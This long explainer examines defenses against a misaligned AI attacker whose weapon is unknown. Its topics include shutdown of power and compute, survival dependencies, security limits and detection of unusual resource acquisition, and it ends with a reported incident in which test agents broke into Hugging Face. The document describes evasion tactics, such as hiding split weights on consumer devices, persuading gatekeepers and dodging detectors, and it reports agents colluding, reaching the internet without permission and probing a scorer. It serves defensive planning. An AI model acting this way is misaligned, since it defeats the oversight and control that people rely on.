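# Defenses that do not depend on foreseeing the attacker's technology

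## Why a defender would plan without knowing the attack

Most research on the dangers of artificial intelligence concerns prevention, by giving AI systems goals that suit their users and supervising systems whose goals cannot be verified. A smaller, newer body of work studies what people could prepare in case prevention fails and a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, acts against people. A measure prepared for that situation is a fallback defense.

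Some fallback defenses protect against one particular danger, as a vaccine stockpile protects against one disease. But an AI system that does research faster than people can might attack with a technology that nobody has thought of, and nobody could have stockpiled a remedy. Governments could therefore also prepare defenses that would apply whatever form the attack took. They could arrange to shut down the computers on which the system runs, or to cut their electricity and networks. They could also spread essential services across many places, keep isolated communities self-sufficient, and watch for unexplained purchases of chips or power.

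Here, the attacker is the misaligned AI system together with all its copies. A vector is the mechanism by which an attack does harm, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack or a device that does not exist yet. Vector-agnostic measures work whatever the vector is. Compute means the chips and machines that AI systems run on, and the calculating capacity they provide.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, a definition it takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The difference matters for planning because a response can still work when regaining control is extremely costly, but only what people did beforehand can help when it is impossible. A response begins with containment, which means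 stopping the attacker from spreading and acting without necessarily removing it.

### The takeover scenario in brief

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument for an AI catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. One route to such power is recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems reach roughly human ability, they can work on improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next, so growth could become exponential. The other route, which the paper calls supernumerosity, doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence. Millions of human-level AIs end up in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and then compete strategically with humans. The paper argues that powerful systems would turn on people because scarce resources and humanity's plans to control AI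 would give them goals that conflict with human ones.

Either route could end in what Gruetzemacher, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all opposition. Regaining control, which before then would take extreme sacrifice, would become impossible. Gruetzemacher argues for preparing in advance because it might delay or prevent this outcome.

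Many people dispute the first premise. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing, and some critics doubt that larger language models will ever plan well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that evidence for one step of such a scenario does not support the whole scenario. A defender does not need to settle these disputes, because preparing for an event makes sense as long as its probability is more than negligible.

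A defender cannot so easily leave open which weapon would be used, but Cappelen and colleagues expressly set aside whether the end would come through military force, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or some other means.

### Where a list of threats stops

Ordinary preparation relies heavily on lists of hazards. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide for state and local planners, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), has headings for nineteen annexes on particular hazards, including civil unrest, drought, tsunamis and radiological incidents, followed by a heading for additional hazards, "as applicable".

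For each entry, planners generally write a scenario, identify the parts of the system it would damage, and estimate the consequences. *Operational resilience* (2015), a paper on critical infrastructure, argues that when the threats are unknown, realistic scenarios are hard to write and spending money to strengthen a component against something hypothetical is hard to justify. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on mobile communications, goes further and argues that strategies that rely mainly on a list of damaging events are unlikely to succeed, because no one can predict some of the disruptions that matter, including phenomena unknown to science.

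*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates how a competent person can fail to foresee that a weapon will work. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis. Speaking as an expert in explosives, he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. But the physics that made the bomb plausible was only a few decades old. Without it, nobody would expect two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, to destroy a city when driven together fast enough.

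Nielsen argues that matter may hold many more surprises of that kind that accident has not yet revealed, because even billions of years are enough to try only a tiny fraction of the ways molecules can combine by chance. A designer with a good theory can go straight to the promising combinations. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the idea of a burning world would seem absurd. Yet anyone who understood the chemistry could set the surface alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark.

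Whether Earth has an equivalent is an open question, as Nielsen acknowledges. An attacker would also have little reason to invent a weapon if a familiar one worked, so preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks is still worthwhile. But nobody knows how much of the danger comes from threats that planners haven't listed, and an attacker that is better at science than the planners is the most likely to find and use one.

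### Starting from what an attack needs and what must survive

A defender can also start planning from the system that needs protecting. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, contrasts risk assessment with resilience analysis. In risk assessment, planners look for a component that is vulnerable to a known or assumed threat, then harden it. In resilience analysis, they identify the system's critical functions and examine how a disturbance of any origin would affect them. The OECD's *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* (2019) calls the second approach "threat agnostic", meaning that planners assume some threat will eventually materialise and do not try to identify it.

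A defender who does not know which attack an AI will choose can still ask what every attack needs and what must survive an attack. An unknown weapon takes energy and materials, and something has to build and deliver it. The attacker itself is software that has to run somewhere, so it has survival dependencies, which are things it cannot do without, such as chips, electricity and networks. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defenses rest on physical and mathematical constraints that no intelligence can get around, for example an energy supply that humans can shut off by hand.

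Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion by asking what an argument for human extinction would have to show. A hazardous process has to produce real effects, these have to spread on a large scale, intervention has to fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe has to follow, and then preservation or recovery has to fail too. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster does not by itself imply that all of them die. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want a separate argument for each transition. A defender can also put a barrier at each transition, and several of those barriers do not depend on knowing how the process began. But they point out that blocking one path leaves the others open, and that one weakness may affect several barriers at once.

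### All-hazards planning and threat-agnostic resilience

Emergency services have used a version of this method, called all-hazards planning, for decades. It grew out of civil defense against nuclear war. In the late 1960s the US Office of Civil Defense commissioned the Disaster Research Center to find out how American towns prepared for emergencies. Quarantelli (1988) recalls in *Local Emergency Management Agencies* that the researchers found local planning to be very poor. Many local civil defense agencies put little faith in their own wartime mission, and the more viable ones took a strong interest in natural disasters. The researchers concluded that better planning for peacetime disasters might also improve readiness for war. The office did not much like the results, and when Quarantelli presented them at the Pentagon, the director of civil defense told him that the priority was the wartime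 mission.

Quarantelli's *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994) drew on some four decades of research to argue that good planning is "generic rather than agent specific", where the agent is whatever causes the disaster. The same kinds of warning persuade people to leave their homes whether the danger is a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. FEMA now gives planners the same advice. Its guide includes annexes for particular hazards, but the base plan covers the tasks that hazards share. Floods, wildfires and chemical releases differ in speed and extent, but all of them may require evacuation and shelters. Government Technology's *All-Hazards Doesn't Mean Plan for Everything* reminds emergency managers that all-hazards planning does not mean a plan for every eventuality, which would exceed any organization's resources even if it could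 foresee them all.

For infrastructure, the corresponding idea is threat-agnostic resilience, which Benjamin Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues (2025) define in *Threat-agnostic resilience* as a system's ability to maintain critical functions whatever the threat. They illustrate the need for it with the Texas power crisis of 2021, when extreme cold disrupted gas supply and electricity generation together, and each depended on the other. Assessments that considered one hazard at a time had missed this. They recommend properties such as separable parts, functions spread over many sites, spare components, variety among components, and the ability to reconfigure, but warn that none of these alone protects a system against every threat.

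The disaster-planning tradition applies less well to an AI attacker than the shared vocabulary suggests. Quarantelli held that disasters differ in ways that matter for planning, such as speed of onset, length of forewarning and scope, and an AI attack could come fast, with little warning and on a wide scale. He also confined his criteria mainly to community disasters, and thought catastrophes different in kind. More important, an adaptive attacker, unlike a flood, observes or predicts the defense and chooses its move accordingly. Gruetzemacher therefore separates adversarial cases from accidents, in which control is lost through, say, many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for human oversight. An automatic cut-off may end an accident, but against an adversary, defenders have to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

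### Three kinds of measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover from it or adapt society to the next one. When the attack vector is unknown, sorting measures by what they act on is more useful. A measure can deny the attacker something it needs, preserve something that people need, or alert defenders that an attack is under way.

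A defender can plan to deny attackers something they need without knowing how they will attack. A front-door lock stops only a burglar who comes through the front door, but the stop valve on a household's water main works for any pipe it supplies. Whoever finds water coming through the ceiling can close the valve before learning which pipe has burst, even if the householder did not know that pipe existed. Stock exchanges have a comparable rule that halts trading during a rapid fall in prices. A plan to shut down compute, electricity or networks applies the same logic to an AI attacker. It also has the valve's two drawbacks, because a shutdown cuts off ordinary users and does nothing about an attack that relies on other resources.

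A preservation measure such as a backup generator protects a hospital from losing electricity, whether a flood, a storm or a saboteur caused the loss, whereas a flood wall protects the supply only from floods. If the generator is in the basement, one flood can knock out both it and the mains. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that planners had counted as independent. On the largest scale, preservation means refuges isolated and self-sufficient enough that their people could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Preservation also covers protection from the defenders' own measures. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that food, medicine and government would continue through it.

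A shop assistant who compares signatures catches only a thief who signs badly. A bank that watches for unusual spending may catch a thief whether he stole the card, copied it or guessed the number, because in each case he spends the money. Similarly, an alarm for AI attacks would look for unusual acquisition of resources, whatever their purpose. The bank will sometimes raise a false alarm and block the card of a customer who is on holiday. The more harm false alarms do, the surer defenders must be before they act. The action threshold is the probability of a real attack above which a given action is worth the disruption it causes. It is low for telephoning a customer and very high for switching off a country's electricity.

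### What such measures might achieve

On one view, defenses planned without knowing the attack are futile against a superior mind. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful systems require arbitrarily reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable a safeguard can be. A superior mind would disable the defenses before revealing itself.

Gruetzemacher argues that such defenses gain time and deter attackers. Containment may delay defeat even if it does not stop the attacker. An AI system considering a takeover also has less reason to expect success if people are well prepared and have credible means of shutting it down.

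A defender might also value these measures mainly for lesser dangers, such as an attacker of modest ability that has not yet spread far, an accident among AI systems, a blackout or an epidemic. Spare generators, stored food and rehearsed shutdown plans would then be worth their cost even if they could do nothing against a superintelligence.

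## What any attacker would need

A defender who does not know how an attacker will strike starts by listing what the attacker needs to survive, then asks whether known physics and present industry would let the attacker do without each item. The attacker will always need energy, because no discovery will let a computer run without it. Human technicians do most of the work of replacing failed server parts today, but nothing in physics prevents machines from doing it, so the attacker will need technicians only until suitable machines exist.

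The defender should also note what the attacker would lose with each item, because an AI system may survive without things it needs to grow or act in the world. Gruetzemacher names at least five of what he calls "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He argues that an advanced system would need all five to function worldwide, but that some of them could be enough to sustain it in one locality or region.

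### The five survival dependencies

Running a large model takes many specialised chips working together, and most of them are in data centers. But a model that isn't running is only a file, which can be stored on a disk without electricity. Gruetzemacher describes how an attacking model could exploit this by splitting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, among many consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that the emergency measures were ending, the program would restart the model across those devices. The restarted model might be extremely slow, but it would have information about how its last attempt failed. Closing every data center would therefore slow an attacker drastically but might not destroy it.

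The copies can use networks to share work, break into other computers, and direct distant machines and people. A data center whose outside cables have been cut can keep computing, but it can affect the outside world only through the people who come and go or through equipment on the site.

Robots could serve an attacker as weapons or as workers, but the two uses require very different machines. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, count autonomous cars and drones among the millions of robots already in use. They imagine robots and drones carrying explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the highways. But a driverless car cannot rewire a transformer or change a circuit board. An attacker still needs people for most such work, and would have to pay, deceive or threaten them.

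Production means the factories and supply chains that make replacements, above all chips. The chip supply chain is unusually narrow. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML alone makes the machines for doing so, according to the *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty on superintelligence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to control AI development mainly through this hardware, because software is harder to monitor. A rival supply chain is physically possible but would take years to build. If the existing factories were lost, the attacker would stop growing, but it would keep running for a long time because installed chips would work until they failed.

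Physics guarantees that any attacker would need power. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that a superintelligence would have to obey the conservation of energy, however well it understood physics. To change the world, it would need an energy industry with a lot of equipment, drawing on sunlight, fuels, rivers or the heat of the Earth, though it would need very little of that industry just to stay in existence.

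### An energy budget

The number of copies a site can run is its power supply divided by the power that each copy uses. Suppose that an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling, and that one copy of the attacker occupies eight accelerators. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of the example, and real ones vary with the model and the hardware. One copy then needs 12 kilowatts. A site with a supply of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run

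1,000,000 kW ÷ (8 × 1.5 kW) ≈ 83,000 copies.

The table shows how the count falls as defenders reduce the supply. The last column gives the time the remaining copies would need to do what the full site does in a day, if they could divide the work perfectly.

| Power remaining | Copies | Time for one day's work of the full site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | about 83,000 | 1 day |
| 100 MW | about 8,300 | 10 days |
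| 1 MW | about 83 | 2.7 years |
| 12 kW | 1 | 228 years |

A 99.9 percent cut would be a remarkable achievement for a defender, but it would still leave 83 copies. The last copy could run on a home backup generator.

These figures overstate the slowdown for tasks whose steps must be done in order, since extra copies never helped much with those. They also count each copy as one worker, but a set of accelerators can usually handle many conversations at once, which multiplies every row by the same factor. Unlike running copies, training a much better model would probably require thousands of accelerators working together for weeks, so a power shortage would hamper the attacker's self-improvement before it threatened its survival.

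Denial is therefore better at limiting how many copies of an attacker can run, and how fast, than at preventing it from existing. The same is true of a worldwide reduction in compute. How much this helps depends on when it happens. A slower attacker gives people more time to trace copies and design countermeasures. But if the attacker has already designed a pathogen and sent instructions to someone able to make it, slowing its thinking does little to stop the pathogen.

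### From impossible to extremely costly

Gruetzemacher would contain an attacker by cutting it off from the infrastructure it depends on. This can work when regaining control is extremely costly, but not when it is impossible. The impossible cases include permanent dystopia and the complete marginalization of humanity, as well as extinction. He treats resilience as a separate task. He also claims that work done beforehand, mostly security engineering, can make it possible, though extremely costly, to regain control in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

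If operators can switch off an electricity grid only through software, an attacker that controls the software decides whether its own computers keep their power, and nobody may be able to overrule it. Hand-operated shutdown equipment that no message can disable would let people cut the attacker's power, however clever it is, if they accept the consequences. Gruetzemacher proposes such equipment for all large-scale generation and distribution, together with a rule that restarting after a shutdown takes two authorized people who prove their identity physically.

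He makes a similar proposal for robots. Each robot would need periodic cryptographic authorization from infrastructure under human control, enforced in its hardware or firmware so that other software could not override it. If each authorization lasted a day, a hijacked fleet would stop within a day unless the attacker had also captured the means of issuing new ones.

Shutdown equipment and expiring authorizations each involve an assumption that must hold if people are to remain able to regain control. Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of such assumptions and keep revising it, but concedes that it is unclear which organization could do this. The experts may miss an assumption, just as they may miss a threat when listing threats. But the assumptions concern equipment that people own and can inspect, whereas listing threats requires anticipating the attacker's inventions.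 However, his examples also assume that systems which are secure now would resist a superintelligence, and for that he relies on work from RAND, an American research organization.

### Limits that no intelligence can pass

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating a superintelligent attacker as a problem in security engineering. An engineer begins with primitives, building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols specify how the primitives work together, practices keep the protocols usable by real people, and a threat model defines exactly what the attacker can do. They hypothesize that a defense can be reliable if its primitives rest on limits that apply to every intelligence.

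Some of these limits are computational. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of a random password, which takes a certain average number of guesses to find by brute force, however intelligent the attacker is. For a random 128-bit key, the average is 2^127 guesses, which would take over five trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second. This limit protects the key only if people keep it secret, because an attacker that finds it written down doesn't need to guess.

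Others concern the movement of information. The capacity of a channel in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks most radio waves, lets the lowest frequencies through, but these can carry very little information, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains. Its author thinks that the number of independent physical channels out of a data center is finite and that defenders can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to attack it. Suppose that a leak of 100 bits per second remained. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years, whereas a message of a thousand characters would take 80 seconds. Limiting bandwidth can stop the attacker from leaving without stopping it from talking.

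Intelligence does not remove all uncertainty either. In chaotic systems, tiny disturbances grow until they dominate the outcome, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that nobody can measure precisely enough to predict such systems indefinitely. An attacker whose plan depends on predicting one far ahead would have to accept a risk of failure.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater show how a defender might combine such limits in a story about Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first AIvan can discover stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. As its abilities grow, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment with Faraday cages, and adopt post-quantum encryption, which relies on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is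 as long as the message and never reused. For any five-letter ciphertext, one possible key turns it into TODAY and another into NEVER, so AIvan cannot tell from the ciphertext which message was sent.

Post-quantum encryption would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems it relies on, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. The one-time pad has been proved secure, but its users have to generate, deliver and destroy the key without AIvan seeing it. Its stronger mathematical guarantee therefore depends more on physical security and on people.

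Each layer of defense forces the attacker to spend more time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, which gives the defenders time to respond. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that these layers give absolute protection.

### Whether people can harden enough of the world

People have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. A Faraday cage does not help if someone inside agrees to carry a message out.

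Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an attacker can get around security protocols through people, but they consider persuasion an uncertain method that also risks exposure. Informal experiments support the view that it is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played an imprisoned AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and some gatekeepers gave in while others held out. Defenders can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve an action. If each of five people independently has an even chance of giving in, the chance that all five do is 1 in 32.

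That protection is weaker across a whole country. An attacker that could approach a hundred such groups would have about a 96 percent chance of winning over every member of at least one. It would also fail with nearly all the others, and anyone in those groups might report it. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but a convincing forged order from a minister could deceive all five members of a group at once.

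*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the crux is whether an attacker can quickly convert persuasion into authority over something critical. Talking a guard into opening a door is of little use if nothing important is behind it. The paper gives a similar answer to the objection that a superintelligence could discover what it needs by reasoning alone. Mathematics does advance that way, but a theorem gives no control over the physical world until someone builds something with it. This reply is less effective against another view the paper records, that existing knowledge is already enough to engineer a catastrophe. In that case the attacker would need only the means to build and deliver a weapon.

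The scale of the work is also a problem, because nuclear weapons, water supplies, food factories and vehicles would all need protection. Carefully evaluating each could take years, which is too slow against a rapidly improving attacker. An attacker with new science might even bypass every protected system.

Hardening is still worth trying because it protects against any system that attacks. A power grid that people can shut off by hand works against both a company's misaligned model and a model whose safeguards a criminal has removed. Aligning the company's model doesn't protect against the criminal's.

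### When the attacker would no longer need people

For now, all five dependencies rely on human workers, who mine the metals, run the power stations, assemble the chips and repair the cooling. An attacker that killed everyone today would probably stop running once enough parts had failed. A RAND study of extinction risk therefore lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers as a condition for a true extinction threat, The Sociable reports. The other conditions are the objective of causing extinction, control over key cyber-physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection.

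The protection has gaps. An attacker could keep people alive and working under its control, which would still count as an impossible case in Gruetzemacher's terms. It might also misjudge its own needs or not value its survival. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that people who have lost control will probably not regain it, so the attacker could take as long as it liked to carry out its plan, including learning to manage without them.

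To stop depending on people, the attacker would need machines that could do everything in the chain, including making more machines. Suppose a robot lasts five years and building its replacement, with all the mining and manufacturing behind it, takes two years of one robot's labor. The robots then spend two fifths of their labor replacing themselves, and the rest is available for power stations and chip factories. If a replacement took six years of labor, the fleet would shrink however well it was organized. A single part that only people could make would also break the chain once stocks ran out. Meeting these conditions is much harder than having many robots, and defenders could watch for progress toward it.

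The robot dependency is nonetheless weakening. Vermeer and colleagues warn of robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and onboard compute with AI of human-level generality. Robots that carry their own chips rely less on data centers and networks. The researchers suggest favoring specialized designs, requiring set levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. But they see few if any comprehensive restrictions that would not harm economic competitiveness.

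More efficient models make an attacker less dependent on data centers and electricity. In the energy budget, a copy that fits on one accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric room heater, so the one-gigawatt site could run about 667,000 copies instead of 83,000. If capable models ran on ordinary laptops, an attacker could spread to machines that nobody considers AI infrastructure. The attacker would probably depend on chip production for longer, because small devices also need chips from advanced factories, but the devices already in people's homes would last for years.

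A dependency is also less useful to defenders once an attacker has had time to spread. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has recently escaped but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. At the other extreme, he describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices, and are hard to eradicate because they are so numerous and widespread. Defenders who found the attacker during the window could cut off a few sites, but stopping a swarm might require cutting off a large part of the infrastructure that everyone uses.

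## Detecting abnormal acquisition of resources

To find an attacker before it spreads, defenders can look for anything gathering chips, electricity, money or access without a good explanation.

In computer security, a signature-based system looks for intruders by comparing activity with a list of known attacks. An anomaly-based system learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signatures are precise about known attacks but useless against new ones, while anomaly detection can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms.

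### Where the signs would appear

The records that could reveal an attacker's growth already exist, because companies keep them for billing, fraud prevention or maintenance.

| Sign | Who holds the data | What is normal | Innocent activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained computing | Cloud companies, data center owners | Use that fits a customer's contract and history | A research deadline, a suddenly popular product, a program someone forgot to stop |
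| Unexplained electricity use | Grid operators, power suppliers | Demand that follows the weather, the working day and known industrial customers | Cryptocurrency mining, a new factory, greenhouse lighting |
| New accounts and payments | Banks, payment firms, cloud and email providers | Accounts with a history and an identifiable owner | Start-ups, seasonal traders, firms that open an account for each project |
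| Bulk purchases | Chip makers, distributors, customs offices | Orders from firms that have somewhere to install the hardware | Resellers, universities, buyers stocking up before a price rise |
| Agents where nobody authorized any | The owner of each network or website | Agents on a register, each with a responsible person | An employee's unapproved tool, a forgotten test |

An agent here is an AI model with tools that let it act on a computer by itself. A young AI company could show all five signs in its first month, and no single record would distinguish it from an attacker.

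Electricity data can locate a large site but not a single copy. Under the earlier energy budget's assumptions, one copy draws 12 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The data also cannot show what the machines are doing. An attacker that displaces other work in a busy data center may leave total power use unchanged.

Defenders can learn more by comparing the power a data center draws with the power its customers' jobs account for. If it draws 100 megawatts and the jobs account for only 90, the other 10 could run about 830 copies, and someone should explain the gap, whatever the copies are for. If the accounting is accurate only to 2 percent, though, about 170 copies could go undetected. The power supplier and the data center would also have to share records they normally keep private, and customers might reasonably object.

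### Sequencing sewage for anything that grows

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the American non-profit SecureBio and researchers at MIT, has been developing a biological detection system on the same principle. An ordinary laboratory test for a virus detects a genetic sequence chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a random sample of all the genetic fragments in a specimen, such as sewage from a treatment plant, wastewater from aircraft or pooled nasal swabs. Software then searches for any sequence that becomes more common week after week.

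Monitoring sewage for material that grows exponentially works without a list of known pathogens, because an infection that spreads from person to person grows roughly exponentially in its early stages, whichever organism causes it. Most other material in sewage, much of it from bacteria, would not be expected to keep doubling.

Detection is difficult because the virus is very rare in the sample. For a respiratory virus, one fragment in ten million is a plausible order of magnitude when 1 percent of the population has caught it in the past week. Suppose that a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week from a city of a million people, and that infections double weekly. It would find, on average, about 5 fragments of the virus in the week when 0.05 percent of people are newly infected, then 10, 20 and 40 in the following weeks. If analysts need all four readings to be confident, they can recognize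 the growth only once 0.4 percent are newly infected in a week and about 8,000 people in total have caught the virus. If collecting, preparing and analyzing the samples takes another two weeks, the total reaches about 32,000 before they can report the growth.

Reading ten times as many fragments would bring detection forward by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 weeks. If a billion fragments cost $1,000 in materials, a rough assumption for the largest machines, the sequencing bill for one site would rise from $52,000 to $520,000 a year. Gaining another 3.3 weeks would take another tenfold increase, to $5.2 million a year. Spending the money on a faster laboratory may be better, since each week saved in processing brings detection forward as much as doubling the number of fragments read.

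Harmless events can trigger this alarm too. Cold viruses spread more every autumn, and plant viruses pass through people into the sewers, so a change in what a city eats can look like an outbreak. Analysts can dismiss most of these false alarms by comparing the sequences with databases. But analysts will miss a pathogen that people do not shed into sewage, and they will be slow to notice one that spreads slowly.

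### Why most alarms would be false

Hostile accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that the false-alarm rate is usually the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He illustrates this with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

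Suppose that cloud companies screen 10 million accounts, of which 10 belong to an attacker. The detector flags 99 percent of hostile accounts and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. The chance that a flagged account is hostile is then

(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 9,999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9.9 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1 percent.

The screening produces about 10,000 false alarms and 10 true ones. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alarm, one round takes more than 400 people a full working day. Perfect detection would barely help, since it would raise the true alarms only from 9.9 to 10. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

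The assumed false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is generous. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed detectors that do not rely on signatures and found them only nominally better than those of 2000. Most still raised a false alarm in about one case in a hundred, and a rate of one in a thousand was rare.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting attackers who use a computer's own legitimate tools. The model produced far more false positives than its designers expected. They still preferred to have analysts review the alerts rather than tune the model to produce fewer, because a stricter detector would miss more real attacks.

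That advice suits a company looking for many unrelated intruders. A defender looking for one attacker with ten accounts may need to catch only one account, if it leads investigators to the others. A detector that spots each hostile account half the time would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times, if its misses are independent. Defenders could then use a stricter rule that raises fewer false alarms. But the misses may not be independent, because ten accounts run by copies of the same system may all behave alike and escape together.

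### Making the alarms usable

Several changes to the screening rule would shrink the pile. The table applies each of them separately to the same 10 million accounts.

| Rule | False alarms | Hostile accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Two signals, fully independent | about 10 | 9.8 | about 50% |
| Two signals, where a tenth of the innocent accounts that trip one also trip the other | about 1,000 | 9.8 | 1% |
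| One signal, then a cheap check that clears 99% of innocent accounts and 5% of hostile ones | about 100 | 9.4 | 9% |
| One signal, applied only to the 10,000 largest accounts, of which 5 are hostile | about 10 | 5 | 33% |

The result in the second row depends mostly on the signals being independent. Computing and electricity are a poor pair, because any customer who runs more machines uses more of both. A better pair might be a jump in computing and a payment method whose owner nobody can identify, since most growing companies can say who pays their bills.

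Checks could start with a cheap automatic request for the customer to confirm their identity, followed by a phone call and, for the few customers still in doubt, a visit. An AI that can write convincing emails and imitate voices might pass the first two checks, so the visit should confirm something physical, such as whether the company's office exists.

Screening only large accounts misses small hostile ones, so a provider can instead ask for more evidence as a customer rents more chips. It might let anyone rent one chip, require identification at a hundred and ask about the purpose at ten thousand. An attacker could respond by splitting its work among thousands of small accounts, as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Defenders would then have to look for what the accounts share, such as payment cards, working hours or the network addresses they contact.

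### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The company running an AI is among the best equipped to notice it misbehaving. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the behavior to May.

The agents worked in isolated environments. They could obtain software through a shared internal service, but OpenAI did not intend it for communication between them. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access.

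On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation of hacking ability and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so this alarm had an unusually good innocent explanation.

The next sign was a clear case of excessive resource use. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the shared service, and it stopped working. Responders then discovered an administrator-level break-in, including an unauthorized user account. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for detection did not yet understand the importance of the agents' communication, and on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

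*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by the AI evaluation organization METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for clues to how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

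Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and cut off their access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits a system in which a language model sorts security alerts, and says that the correlation between alerts exposed the break-in. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which covers the company's later account, reports that several layers of security had produced signals that nobody prioritized or combined during the attack. The intruders carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, with the largest share on a Saturday.

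When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a new alarm about unusual account activity inside OpenAI led responders to the evaluation, and they began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference presentation, reports that this was how OpenAI learned the two incidents were the same.

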